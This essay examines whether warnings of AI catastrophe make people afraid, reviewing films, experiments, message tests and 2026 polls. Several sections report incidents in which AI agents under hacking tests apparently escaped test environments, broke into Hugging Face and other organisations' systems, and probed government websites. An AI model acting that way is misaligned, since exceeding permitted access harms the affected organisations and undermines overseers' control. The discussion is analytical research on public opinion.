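*The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) is a better test, because the disaster in it has no precedent. In the film, global warming shuts down an ocean current and brings on a new ice age within days. In *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), Anthony Leiserowitz found that Americans who had seen the film were more worried about global warming than those who had not, thought a range of harmful effects more likely, and were more willing to do something about it. Some of this difference may have existed beforehand, since people who already worry about the climate are more likely to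 see such a film. Only about one adult in ten saw it in the cinema, so even if it had made an extra 10% of its audience worried, the national figure would have risen by only one percentage point.

Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, surveyed filmgoers in Britain and found that the film made people more concerned about climate change, at least in the short term, but less inclined to believe that it would cause extreme events. Presumably the plot was so far-fetched that it made real forecasts of disaster seem like fiction too. This split between feeling and judgement fits the risk-as-feelings hypothesis better than the affect heuristic. But Lowe and colleagues measured stated concern soon after an exciting film, so they did not show that anyone was still afraid a month later.

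A film can show people a danger and raise their concern, but it does not give them a reason to believe what they see. A flood in their own street shows them the danger and gives them a reason to believe it.

### A narrower claim

The strict claim is false, since shoppers turned against spray cans when the only evidence of danger came from laboratories and computer models. A narrower claim survives better: being known through statistics does not by itself prevent fear, but a hazard will cause little fear if it lacks an image, seems remote and has no personal link to the people it threatens. The table compares the cases in this section with radon and global warming:

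| Hazard | Image | Link to the body | Culprit | Simple step | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spray cans, 1975 | the can | skin cancer | manufacturers | buy a roll-on | use fell quickly |
| Nuclear waste, 1989 | bombs, poison | radiation | the government | vote against the site | strong opposition |
| Modified food in Britain, 1999 | "Frankenstein food" | eating it | biotechnology companies | buy something else | shops withdrew products |
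| Year-2000 fault, 1999 | empty shops | none | hardly anyone | store food and water | mostly calm, some precautions |
| Radon, 1980s | none | lung cancer | none | buy a test kit | mostly calm |
| Global warming, 2001 | few | indirect | almost everyone | none with much effect | mostly calm |

Radon doesn't fit the narrower claim well, because it was both near and personal and still caused little alarm. Nuclear waste and genetically modified food are hard to interpret for a different reason: nuclear bombs and diseased beef had already done visible harm, and we can't know how people would have reacted to the waste or the food otherwise.

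The table also gives reason to be suspicious of this kind of explanation, because with five or six possible ingredients, anyone who already knows the public's reaction can nearly always find one that a frightening hazard had and a boring one lacked. Four of the six cases were also chosen because they seemed likely to have frightened people. Researchers could test the claim properly by choosing new hazards, rating each for image, nearness and personal link, and predicting the public's reaction before measuring it.

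## Can warnings of AI catastrophe produce fear?

The idea that people fear only what they can picture, what seems near or what touches their own lives suggests a pessimistic argument about AI:

1. A danger frightens people only if they can picture it, if it seems near, or if they have experienced something like it.
2. People learn about AI catastrophe from forecasts and arguments, which give them no picture, no sense of nearness and no experience.
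3. So warnings alone will not frighten them.

Any one of the three would be enough under the first premise, so the argument works only if AI catastrophe lacks all of them. The premise also has to allow for second-hand experience, since Nevadans seem to have been alarmed by Yucca Mountain partly because of the bombs dropped on Japan more than forty years earlier.

### Pictures from films

People have had pictures of hostile machines for decades, so the second premise is wrong to assume that they lack them. Specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* complained that Hollywood and science fiction dominate stories about AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) mention *The Matrix*, *Terminator*, *Westworld* and *Ex Machina* as familiar reference points for a loss of human control. But they doubt that these films help much, because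 charismatic heroes and killer robots make an AI takeover seem like fiction.

This objection is about belief. Everyone knows the Terminator is not real, and a far-fetched film can make a danger seem less credible, as *The Day After Tomorrow* apparently did. A film may also give people the wrong picture of the danger. Someone who imagines a metal skeleton with a gun may not be alarmed by software that quietly copies itself to another computer.

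Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups that a message-testing firm ran with conservative and liberal men and women. In July, the firm argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced those warnings with an account of that summer's Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked outside systems. Participants now found catastrophic risks plausible, and many were horrified. They began to mention *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*.

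The evidence is too weak to conclude that people got the picture from films and believed it because of the incident. The August script itself referred to science fiction and Hollywood, which may be why people thought of films. The firm had also changed other parts of the script, for instance by replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. The groups were small, and the firm's summary includes no scores.

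Still, most participants had never heard of the incident. They learned about it from a short description, as they might learn about a forecast, and it apparently horrified many of them. This counts against any version of the first premise that requires first-hand experience. It does not show that a forecast could have horrified them, because the incident had actually happened.

AI catastrophe also sounds like a hazard that people dread, but this is a guess based on the wording of the rating scales. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* does not test this guess, because ratings of risk, benefit and overall value would not place AI catastrophe on the dread and unknown factors. Testing it would require a study like the one Weber's student did on climate change.

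*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises the related possibility that describing AI systems in human terms makes speculative ones intuitively vivid. Its reviewers add that this effect needs more research.

### Near dates

The second premise also assumes that AI catastrophe seems remote, but many people expected very powerful AI soon even before the latest forecasts. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked Americans how many years away they thought different kinds of AI were. The median guess was two years for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what a human mind can, and five years for superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human minds. These medians exclude everyone who answered "never", so they overstate how soon the public as a whole expected such AI. People who expect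 superintelligence in five years may also look forward to it.

In a more direct test, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang showed people forecasts that "transformative AI" would arrive on dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. The earlier dates made people only slightly more worried and did not significantly change their views on government safety nets (UC Merced, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, 2025).

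In the countdown experiments, by contrast, a difference of a few minutes changed people's heart rates. One explanation is that the volunteers had no reason to doubt the experimenter about when the shock would come, whereas a reader can easily dismiss a forecast about 2026 as hype. Another is that fear only starts to rise when a danger is hours or days away, in which case even an accurate forecast of catastrophe in two years would come too early to frighten anyone. Menon and Zhang's experiment was about work, so it doesn't show whether dates matter more when people's lives are threatened.

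According to the German broadcaster DW, researchers found that the end of the world feels distant and abstract to most Americans, but "personal and imminent" to one in three. Billet, one of the researchers, says that people who expect the world to end in their lifetime fear risks such as AI more than others do, and want to take costly action to stop those risks.

This suggests that feelings of nearness and fear go together, but it doesn't show that warnings about AI cause either. Petrova (2026) explains in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that some of these people expect a religious prophecy to come true. They may have feared the end of the world long before they heard of AI, and only added AI to the ways it could happen.

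### What the experiments measured

A woman who watches a video warning of AI catastrophe could easily raise her estimate of its probability from 5% to 20%, and tell a pollster that she is now "very concerned", without feeling afraid. Most studies of AI warnings have measured only probability estimates and stated concern.

#### Extinction headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments, three online studies run between February and June 2024 with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or five about its benefits. A control group read none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT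 rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third, about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 and was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. The headlines did not consistently reduce people's concern about present harms, an effect that critics of extinction warnings had feared. Every group thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe but expected both to have a similar impact if they occurred.

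These ratings are judgements about what AI can do, not reports of fear. The researchers' university, the University of Zurich, nevertheless wrote in its announcement of the results, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that the texts had "amplified fears". The second study did ask about feelings towards AI, but the main text of the article gives no result for that question. Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, also uses "fear" in the headline for a study of attitudes. Most people in that study tended to disagree with extremely negative views of AI. They may well have been unafraid, but their disagreement doesn't establish that.

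#### An evening at Harvard

An hour with a committed speaker might be a stronger warning than a few headlines. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone. He spoke for 13 minutes, then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared 89 people's answers before and after the event.

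People estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment by choosing one of seven ranges, and 61% chose the same range both times. The average, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look larger than it was. The median could only move in jumps, and here it moved from the 40–60% range to the next one up.

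How much people already knew made a large difference:

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The argument therefore seems to persuade newcomers, though there were only 15 of them and they had chosen to spend an evening on the subject. The audience's median estimate before the talk was also unusually high, at 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023, although the Harvard question also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The comparison leaves out about half of the roughly 180 people present, and those who stayed to answer again may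 have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker.

Kestin and Soares did not ask audience members how they felt. Before the talk, 57% of them put the risk at 40% or more, so this audience was well suited to testing whether people who give very high estimates are also afraid.

Arguments seem to have less effect without a speaker. In the informal survey behind *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, written arguments for AI risk pushed people's views of the risk up only slightly more than down.

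#### Fearful articles and a single victim

A student experiment from around 2023 randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a frightening article about AI catastrophe, a hopeful one, one that moved from fear to hope, or none. Those who read an article then reported the emotions they had felt while reading it.

The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. It increased the share of people who called the risk "extremely high" from 2% to 9% and cut the share who called it "extremely low" to a third of the control group's. Reported fear seemed to be the main reason for these effects, although readers also found this article less credible, which reduced its effect. All three articles increased support for regulating AI, with no significant difference between them. The frightening one increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most.

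If these results are right, a written warning can frighten people before any catastrophe, contrary to the argument's conclusion. But there was only one article of each kind, so the articles may have differed in more than their emotional tone. People who had just read that AI might kill everyone may also have said they were afraid because it seemed the appropriate answer. Some may have become afraid because they judged the risk to be high, in which case their fear would not explain the judgement.

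*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes another experiment from the same period, which Tabi Ward led for her honours thesis. She and her colleagues gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia a short story about one of several AI risks, such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one that described the scale of the problem in statistics. All the stories raised concern, but the ones with a victim raised it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. Because a replication of the identifiable-victim effect in donations failed, this result also needs repeating.

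The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was also the only story not based on a news report, which is a problem for the view that people need to see harm before they worry. But nerve gas is a real weapon that already scored high on dread in Slovic's map of hazards, and the story could draw on that dread. Readers had to imagine a new use for a familiar weapon, which is easier than imagining how a superintelligent machine would end the human race.

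#### Did anyone measure fear?

The student experiment is the only one of these that reports how afraid people felt after a warning:

| Study | Estimate of the danger | Stated concern | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | yes | only through ratings of the danger | no result in the main text |
| Kestin and Soares | yes | whether the risk should be a global priority | no |
| Frightening and hopeful articles | yes | support for regulation and a pause | yes, in readers' own reports |
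| *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* | no | yes | no |
| Engagious | whether catastrophe seemed plausible | in discussion | only the firm's remark that many were horrified |

In none of these experiments did the researchers record heart rate or sweating, as Monat did with volunteers waiting for a shock, or ask a month later whether anyone had lost sleep. So there is some evidence that warnings can make people feel afraid while they read an article, but these experiments don't show whether warnings can cause stronger or more lasting fear.

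Psychiatrists have begun to describe people whose fear of AI lasts. Jo (2026), in *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, includes "existential and catastrophic anxiety about the future" among five kinds of distress about AI. Jo writes that imagined scenarios, media stories and experts' warnings can all strengthen this anxiety, and that it need not come only from direct encounters with AI. This is the opposite of what the pessimistic argument predicts. But the paper is a narrative review with little evidence about causes. It also notes that a tendency to interpret uncertain events as catastrophes may make such fear worse, so warnings may cause visceral fear mainly in people who are already anxious. Surveys have measured this kind of anxiety, including one in Saudi Arabia by Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024), *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, but a survey taken at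 a single time can't show whether a warning caused it.

### Do extinction warnings fail to move people to act?

Campaigners care more about whether people act than whether they are afraid. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that warnings of extinction have failed by this standard. Three years of prominent warnings after ChatGPT's release had not produced a mass movement. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, and searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported that a 16-year-old had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. The researchers conclude that campaigners should talk about harms close to people's lives, especially harms to their jobs and children, and use the resulting pressure to win rules that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

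In October 2025, they also tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the ones in each set that would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Those about extinction came last overall, and last or second-last in most demographic groups.

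All four researchers work for organisations with an interest in influencing the public or policymakers: the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They believe AI could cause human extinction, so they have no obvious motive to play down the danger. But they recommend a campaign strategy as well as reporting a finding, and their conclusion about that strategy is stronger than their evidence supports.

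A test like this can only rank messages against each other, so the message ranked last of the 18 could still persuade someone to sign a petition. People also only predicted what would persuade them, without signing anything.

The ranking does not fit the explanation very well either. If people respond to near and personal harms, messages about mental health and inequality should have done well, but people often chose these as the least persuasive too. One unpopular message about an AI therapist explains much of the poor result for mental health. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about extinction, although hardly any Americans have personal experience of such weapons. This result and the nerve-agent story suggest that the lack of a clear picture weakens extinction messages more than the lack of a personal link does.

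Other surveys also cast doubt on the importance of a personal link. In October 2025, the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans about 16 possible problems with AI. In *Study Report*, Travis M. found that 43% were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and 2.4% were the reverse. The use of AI by authoritarian governments, which most Americans have never experienced, ranked third, just ahead of job losses. Superintelligence ranked lower, but respondents were on average at least "somewhat concerned" about it. However, the survey measured stated concern, and visceral fear may still depend on a threat to oneself.

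Harms to jobs have not clearly mobilised people either. In Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups, participants cared a great deal about their work but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) note that people widely expect AI to transform the labour market, but it has not become a strongly polarising political issue in advanced democracies. An issue can mobilise people without dividing them, but it would be hard to argue from these findings that talk of jobs has mobilised people more than talk of extinction has.

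*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that Americans who saw more risk in AI were considerably more likely to support slowing its development and banning some kinds of AI. This is only a correlation, and it concerns AI's risks in general, but it fits the student experiment, in which people who felt more fear supported a pause more strongly.

There may also be no mass movement simply because most people had not heard the warnings. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that donors who worried about extinction spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade, mostly on persuading elite institutions. All the videos on the campaign group ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. When the group paid popular YouTubers to cover the subject, one video drew 1.6 million views and another 1.8 million. Campaigners have only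 recently begun to address the public on this scale, so it is too early to say that the public has ignored them. View counts also don't show whether anyone was frightened or did anything afterwards.

Trippenbach and colleagues count *The Day After* as a film that did mobilise people about an unprecedented catastrophe, an awkward precedent that they have to explain. They reply in a footnote that nuclear war was not remote from experience in 1983, because schoolchildren had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions of older people remembered bombed cities. The reply is fair, but it implies that a smaller, related event can make a much larger catastrophe seem real. The Hugging Face story may have done this for the focus groups in August 2026, nine months after the footnote appeared.

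Their psychological explanations also differ on whether warnings frighten people. They suggest that people dismiss talk of extinction to defend themselves against the profound anxiety that reminders of death cause, but also that people find the danger too abstract to relate to, in which case a warning would hardly frighten them. Both could be true of different people, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for either in the case of AI. An experiment could distinguish the two by measuring how much people sweat while they read extinction messages. Readers who go on to dismiss the messages should still react strongly if reminders of death are the problem, but only about as much as they would to a weather report if the danger is too abstract.

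## Public concern before and after the AI incidents of 2026

If people are calm about AI catastrophe because they know it only from forecasts, they should become more alarmed when AI systems actually get out of control. The summer of 2026 provided a rough test of this.

On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI found that the intruders were probably its own AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves), which it had been testing for hacking ability. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during tests, and in September OpenAI disclosed that agents had also probed US government websites. The incidents harmed computer systems but didn't physically injure anyone.

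These events had some of the features that seem to make a hazard frightening, since they had actually happened and there were companies to blame. But there was little to photograph, no threat to anyone's health and nothing obvious that an ordinary person could do. Many people, including most participants in the August focus groups described earlier, had not heard of the events, so even a strong reaction among those who had might have little effect on a national average.

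### Did concern rise?

The best evidence comes from a question Quinnipiac University asked both before and after July, which was whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In March, 55% expected more harm than good, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Quinnipiac's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports 53%. Opinion therefore soured considerably in the year before the incidents and hardly changed after them.

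Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity* reports that the September poll sampled 1,202 adults, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. If the March poll was about as precise, the difference between the two has a margin of about 5 points (3.5 × √2), so the true change could be anywhere from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 3. A large increase is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. The question also concerns daily life, and someone could become more afraid that AI will one day escape human control while still expecting it to be useful at work.

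Polls on whether AI is developing too fast show no clear rise in concern either, though different pollsters conducted them. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held this view in February, and YouGov (2026) found 71% in May. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% chose "too fast" in an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In Pew's poll, 16% were not sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion. Among people with an opinion, the share who said "too fast" was about 75% in February and 65% in October. The drop probably reflects the different questions rather than a calmer public, but it is not evidence of growing alarm.

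Reuters/Ipsos polls found that 39% of Americans called AI's impact negative, compared with 36% in August. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. It is also much smaller than the differences between pollsters, since YouGov (2026) had already found in March that 47% expected mostly or entirely negative effects on society.

Support for caution on AI had little room to grow after the Hugging Face disclosure because it was already high. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll from December 2025, seven months before the disclosure, in which 8 in 10 voters favoured a careful approach to AI over rapid advancement. In September 2026, Quinnipiac found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. The questions differ, but large majorities favoured caution in both polls.

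### Worry about extinction

Questions about extinction come closer to asking about AI catastrophe, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked Americans "how concerned, if at all" they were about the possibility that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports that this share had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024. YouGov (2025) found that concern had risen again since March 2025, well before the 2026 incidents.

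Other pollsters have asked about extinction in their own words. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll by the magazine *The Argument* from just before the incidents. Blaze News (2026) reports one that the research firm Public First carried out for Politico in September. The table gives the main results:

| Pollster | Dates | Sample (US) | Question | Result |
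|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | Concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 19% very, 27% somewhat |
| YouGov | 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | The same | 18% very, 25% somewhat |
| YouGov, reported by MarketingProfs | 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | The same | 36% very or somewhat |
| *The Argument*, reported by Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% likely |
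| Politico/Public First, reported by Blaze News | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | How great a risk AI poses of destroying humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 adults | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very, 35% somewhat |

Quinnipiac's 73% comes from a question about a much weaker claim than the earlier 36%, so the two figures do not show that concern doubled in less than two years. A person who thinks the chance of extinction is 2% can agree that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival, but might not worry that it "will cause" the end of the human race. Quinnipiac's release gives no earlier figure for its question, so the 73% cannot show a change. Politico's 63%, which includes everyone who saw at least a moderate risk, cannot be compared with *The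 Argument*'s 27% either, because a person can see a moderate risk without thinking extinction is likely.

The phrase "how concerned" in YouGov's question is also ambiguous. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* noted that it could mean how concerned people are given how likely they think extinction is, or how much extinction would concern them if it happened. On the second reading, someone who is sure that extinction will never happen could still give the strongest possible answer.

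Another poll from early 2026, by YouGov, found that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. This may not be a reliable baseline for concern about AI, because naming AI might have produced a higher figure, much as naming terrorism did in the flight-insurance study. If people were perfectly consistent, 41% would be the most that concern about AI could have been at the time, since AI is a technology.

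After the incidents, people worried more about humans misusing AI than about AI agents acting on their own. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, found that most worried AI would act on its own to harm people, but a larger majority worried that people would use it to do harm. Human criminals are easier to picture than software with aims of its own, which may explain part of the difference. The difference may also reflect a considered judgement about which danger is greater.

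### Opposite movements in the two parties

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Much of the rise among liberals may have come before July 2026. Even if the incidents raised concern about extinction, concern among conservatives was apparently still no higher than in 2023.

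Confidence in AI also shifted along party lines. According to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), the share of people who were confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans between late 2024 and August 2026. Overall confidence barely changed and stood at 46% in August.

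News of the incidents reached both parties, so it cannot by itself explain why they moved in opposite directions. The change of president is a more likely cause, because Donald Trump has opposed slowing AI development and many Republicans trust him. The incidents might still have alarmed Democrats more than Republicans, as California's wildfires seem to have done.

Opinions about the speed of AI development may have divided in the same way. At the end of May, YouGov found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. By October, an AP-NORC poll found that about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought so, as reported in Daily Sabah's *Americans across party lines want AI kept under human control*. Some of this change could come from differences between the two polls. The parties are closer on the risk of extinction. In Politico's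 poll, 72% of people on the left and 61% on the right saw at least a moderate risk.

### Warnings and campaigning

By the middle of September, Americans had heard warnings about AI as well as news of the break-ins. A researcher had resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him. Public First began its interviews the next day. Any alarm in the September polls could therefore be a response to the warnings rather than to the incidents. This would count against the idea that people need events to alarm them, because a warning only describes a danger, even if it comes from the head of an AI company.

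Polls from August are more useful for separating the two influences, because they came after the first disclosures and before the September warnings. Rutgers found overall confidence in AI about where it had been in late 2024, though it could have risen and then fallen in between. The Reuters/Ipsos figure of 36% is also from August, so if the later rise to 39% was real, it happened during the weeks of warnings and further disclosures, not in July. Neither question was about catastrophe.

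It may be impossible to fully separate the effect of the incidents from that of the warnings. A warning about agents that escape human control is easier to believe after some have broken into a company, so the incidents could have had much of their effect by making the warnings credible. A pollster could investigate this by asking people which of the stories they had heard, but people who follow AI news closely probably differ from others in how much they worried about AI beforehand.

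The midterm election campaign gave people other reasons to dislike AI. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) describes a *Washington Post* analysis of candidates' online posts about the data centres that run AI. The posts went from mostly positive in 2024 to significantly negative in 2026. Candidates complained about electricity costs, land, water and a lack of jobs. A voter who heard these complaints but had never thought about rogue agents might still tell a pollster in October that AI was developing too fast.

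### How high a priority?

All of these polls measured stated concern. Asking people which issues matter most to them is one way to look for something stronger. In the poll that Jain describes, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two. People who felt visceral fear that AI would kill everyone would probably have listed it. Some of that quarter may have been thinking of the distant future or answered "likely" without much thought. Others may have expected a catastrophe but felt little about it, as the risk-as-feelings hypothesis allows.

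The incidents and warnings did not make AI a leading issue by November. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs came well ahead of AI. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) quotes the pollster Brent Buchanan, whose Republican firm Cygnal surveyed voters after the election, as saying that AI came last among the things that drove their vote, at 1%. Mills adds that Cygnal's respondents listed AI companies among the industries that Democrats should crack down on, alongside health insurers and drug companies. In the national exit poll, CBS News (2026) found that the economy was voters' top issue, followed by the state of democracy.

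The 1% is weaker evidence of calm than it seems. Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI. A voter who was terrified of AI but saw no difference between the candidates on the issue would have had to choose between them on something else. When AP-NORC asked about AI without making people rank it against the cost of living, about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

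### Signs of felt fear

Pollsters have sometimes asked about feelings directly. Between 31 March and 2 April 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adults which words on a list described how they felt about advances in AI. The most common choices were "cautious" (54%), "concerned" (47%) and "skeptical" (38%), and people can be all three without being frightened. Repeating the question after July would show whether more people chose stronger words, which would be better evidence about fear than another question about concern.

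People also kept using AI while they worried about it. Quinnipiac's March release, also called *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reported that use was increasing as opinions of AI worsened, and Rutgers found in August that 48% of daily users were worried. This suggests that most worried users did not feel a strong urge to avoid it. But giving up a chatbot would not protect anyone from an AI catastrophe, so even a frightened person might see no point in stopping.

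The clearest descriptions of fear were about work. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said that young union members in Michigan felt "so much stress and fear" about what AI would mean for their jobs. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could "just see" driverless trucks running day and night on the motorway near him. He also mentioned *Terminator*, but said his main concern was losing his job. He said he could do nothing to control AI in general. Theusch is only one person, but he worried most about the danger he could picture on his own road.

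Job fears also appear in surveys. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026) reports Pew's finding that the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. This measures what people expect rather than how they feel, and the share had been rising for reasons unrelated to break-ins.

### Votes against data centres

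Voters did act against the AI industry in November. Mills reports that opponents of data-centre development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) adds that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. This is consistent with Cygnal's 1%, because a voter can have several major factors, only one of which decides their vote.

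But these votes were mostly not about rogue AI. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults, taken after the first disclosures, in which 65% opposed data centres in their communities. When the researchers asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry, and that would include people whose distrust was unrelated to the incidents.

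People's stated reasons for opposing data centres may not fully explain their opposition. CBS News found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good were opposed to data centres in their communities, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them. Under the affect heuristic, people who dislike AI might judge a data centre's effect on the water supply more harshly. Buchanan heard focus-group participants call the buildings "soulless", and some wondered whether the buildings would be used to spy on people. The legal scholar Nathaniel Persily thought wider anxiety about AI had influenced people's views. But data centres can use a great deal of water and electricity, and he warned against dismissing people's objections as irrational.

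The contests over data centres resemble the protests over contaminated soil in Vernon. A data centre is a visible building in a particular town, with an owner to blame, and residents can stop it with a single vote. An agent that escapes from a test also has an owner, but it is not visible or tied to a town, and residents cannot stop it with a vote.

### Did concern fade?

Stated concern about extinction has fallen before, by 10 points in YouGov's polls between April 2023 and the end of 2024, even though AI systems became much more capable in that time. People may have grown used to AI, as they do to unusual weather, or they may have stopped hearing about extinction in the news.

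How public concern changed after September 2026 is less clear. Most voters in the November exit poll thought AI did more harm than good, but a majority of Americans had already held that view in March. The November polls covered votes and data centres, not extinction. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports two waves of the same questions about AI, in February and March and in June and July. A third wave several months after the incidents would show whether attitudes had changed and whether the change had lasted.

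## What the presence or absence of fear says about the danger

People draw opposite conclusions about AI catastrophe from the same psychology. Those who think the danger is exaggerated can argue as follows:

1. Fear depends on vivid images, novelty and dread much more than on probability.
2. AI catastrophe is new, seems uncontrollable and comes with ready-made images from films.
3. So people would fear it even if it were very unlikely, and their fear is no reason to believe in it.

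Those who think the danger is neglected can start from the same place:

1. Fear depends on vivid images and nearness much more than on probability.
2. AI catastrophe reaches people as forecasts and arguments, with no experience behind them.
3. So people would be calm even if it were likely, and their calm is no reason to feel safe.

The two descriptions of AI catastrophe conflict, though each could be true of different people. Their conclusions are compatible, and fear and calm may both be unreliable guides to the danger. But it is a mistake to infer that the danger is small because fear is unreliable, or large because calm is. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever anyone makes toast is poor evidence of a fire, but that doesn't mean the house is safe.

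An example with invented numbers shows how little the public's fear or calm should change an estimate of the danger. Suppose a woman puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 10% before she learns how the public feels. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the public would be frightened if a catastrophe were coming, and a 25% chance that it would be frightened if one were not. By Bayes' rule, learning that the public is frightened should raise her estimate to about 12%, and learning that it is calm should lower it to about 9%. If she ignores the public's feelings, her estimate stays at 10%, which she has to justify on other grounds.

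### Feelings that have had practice

The premise both sides share is not true of every feeling. Weber notes that associative thinking depends on real-world experience, and that experienced people make better decisions with it than novices do. A nurse may feel uneasy about a patient before she can explain why. Her unease is evidence of danger if she has felt it about many patients before and found out within days which of them got worse.

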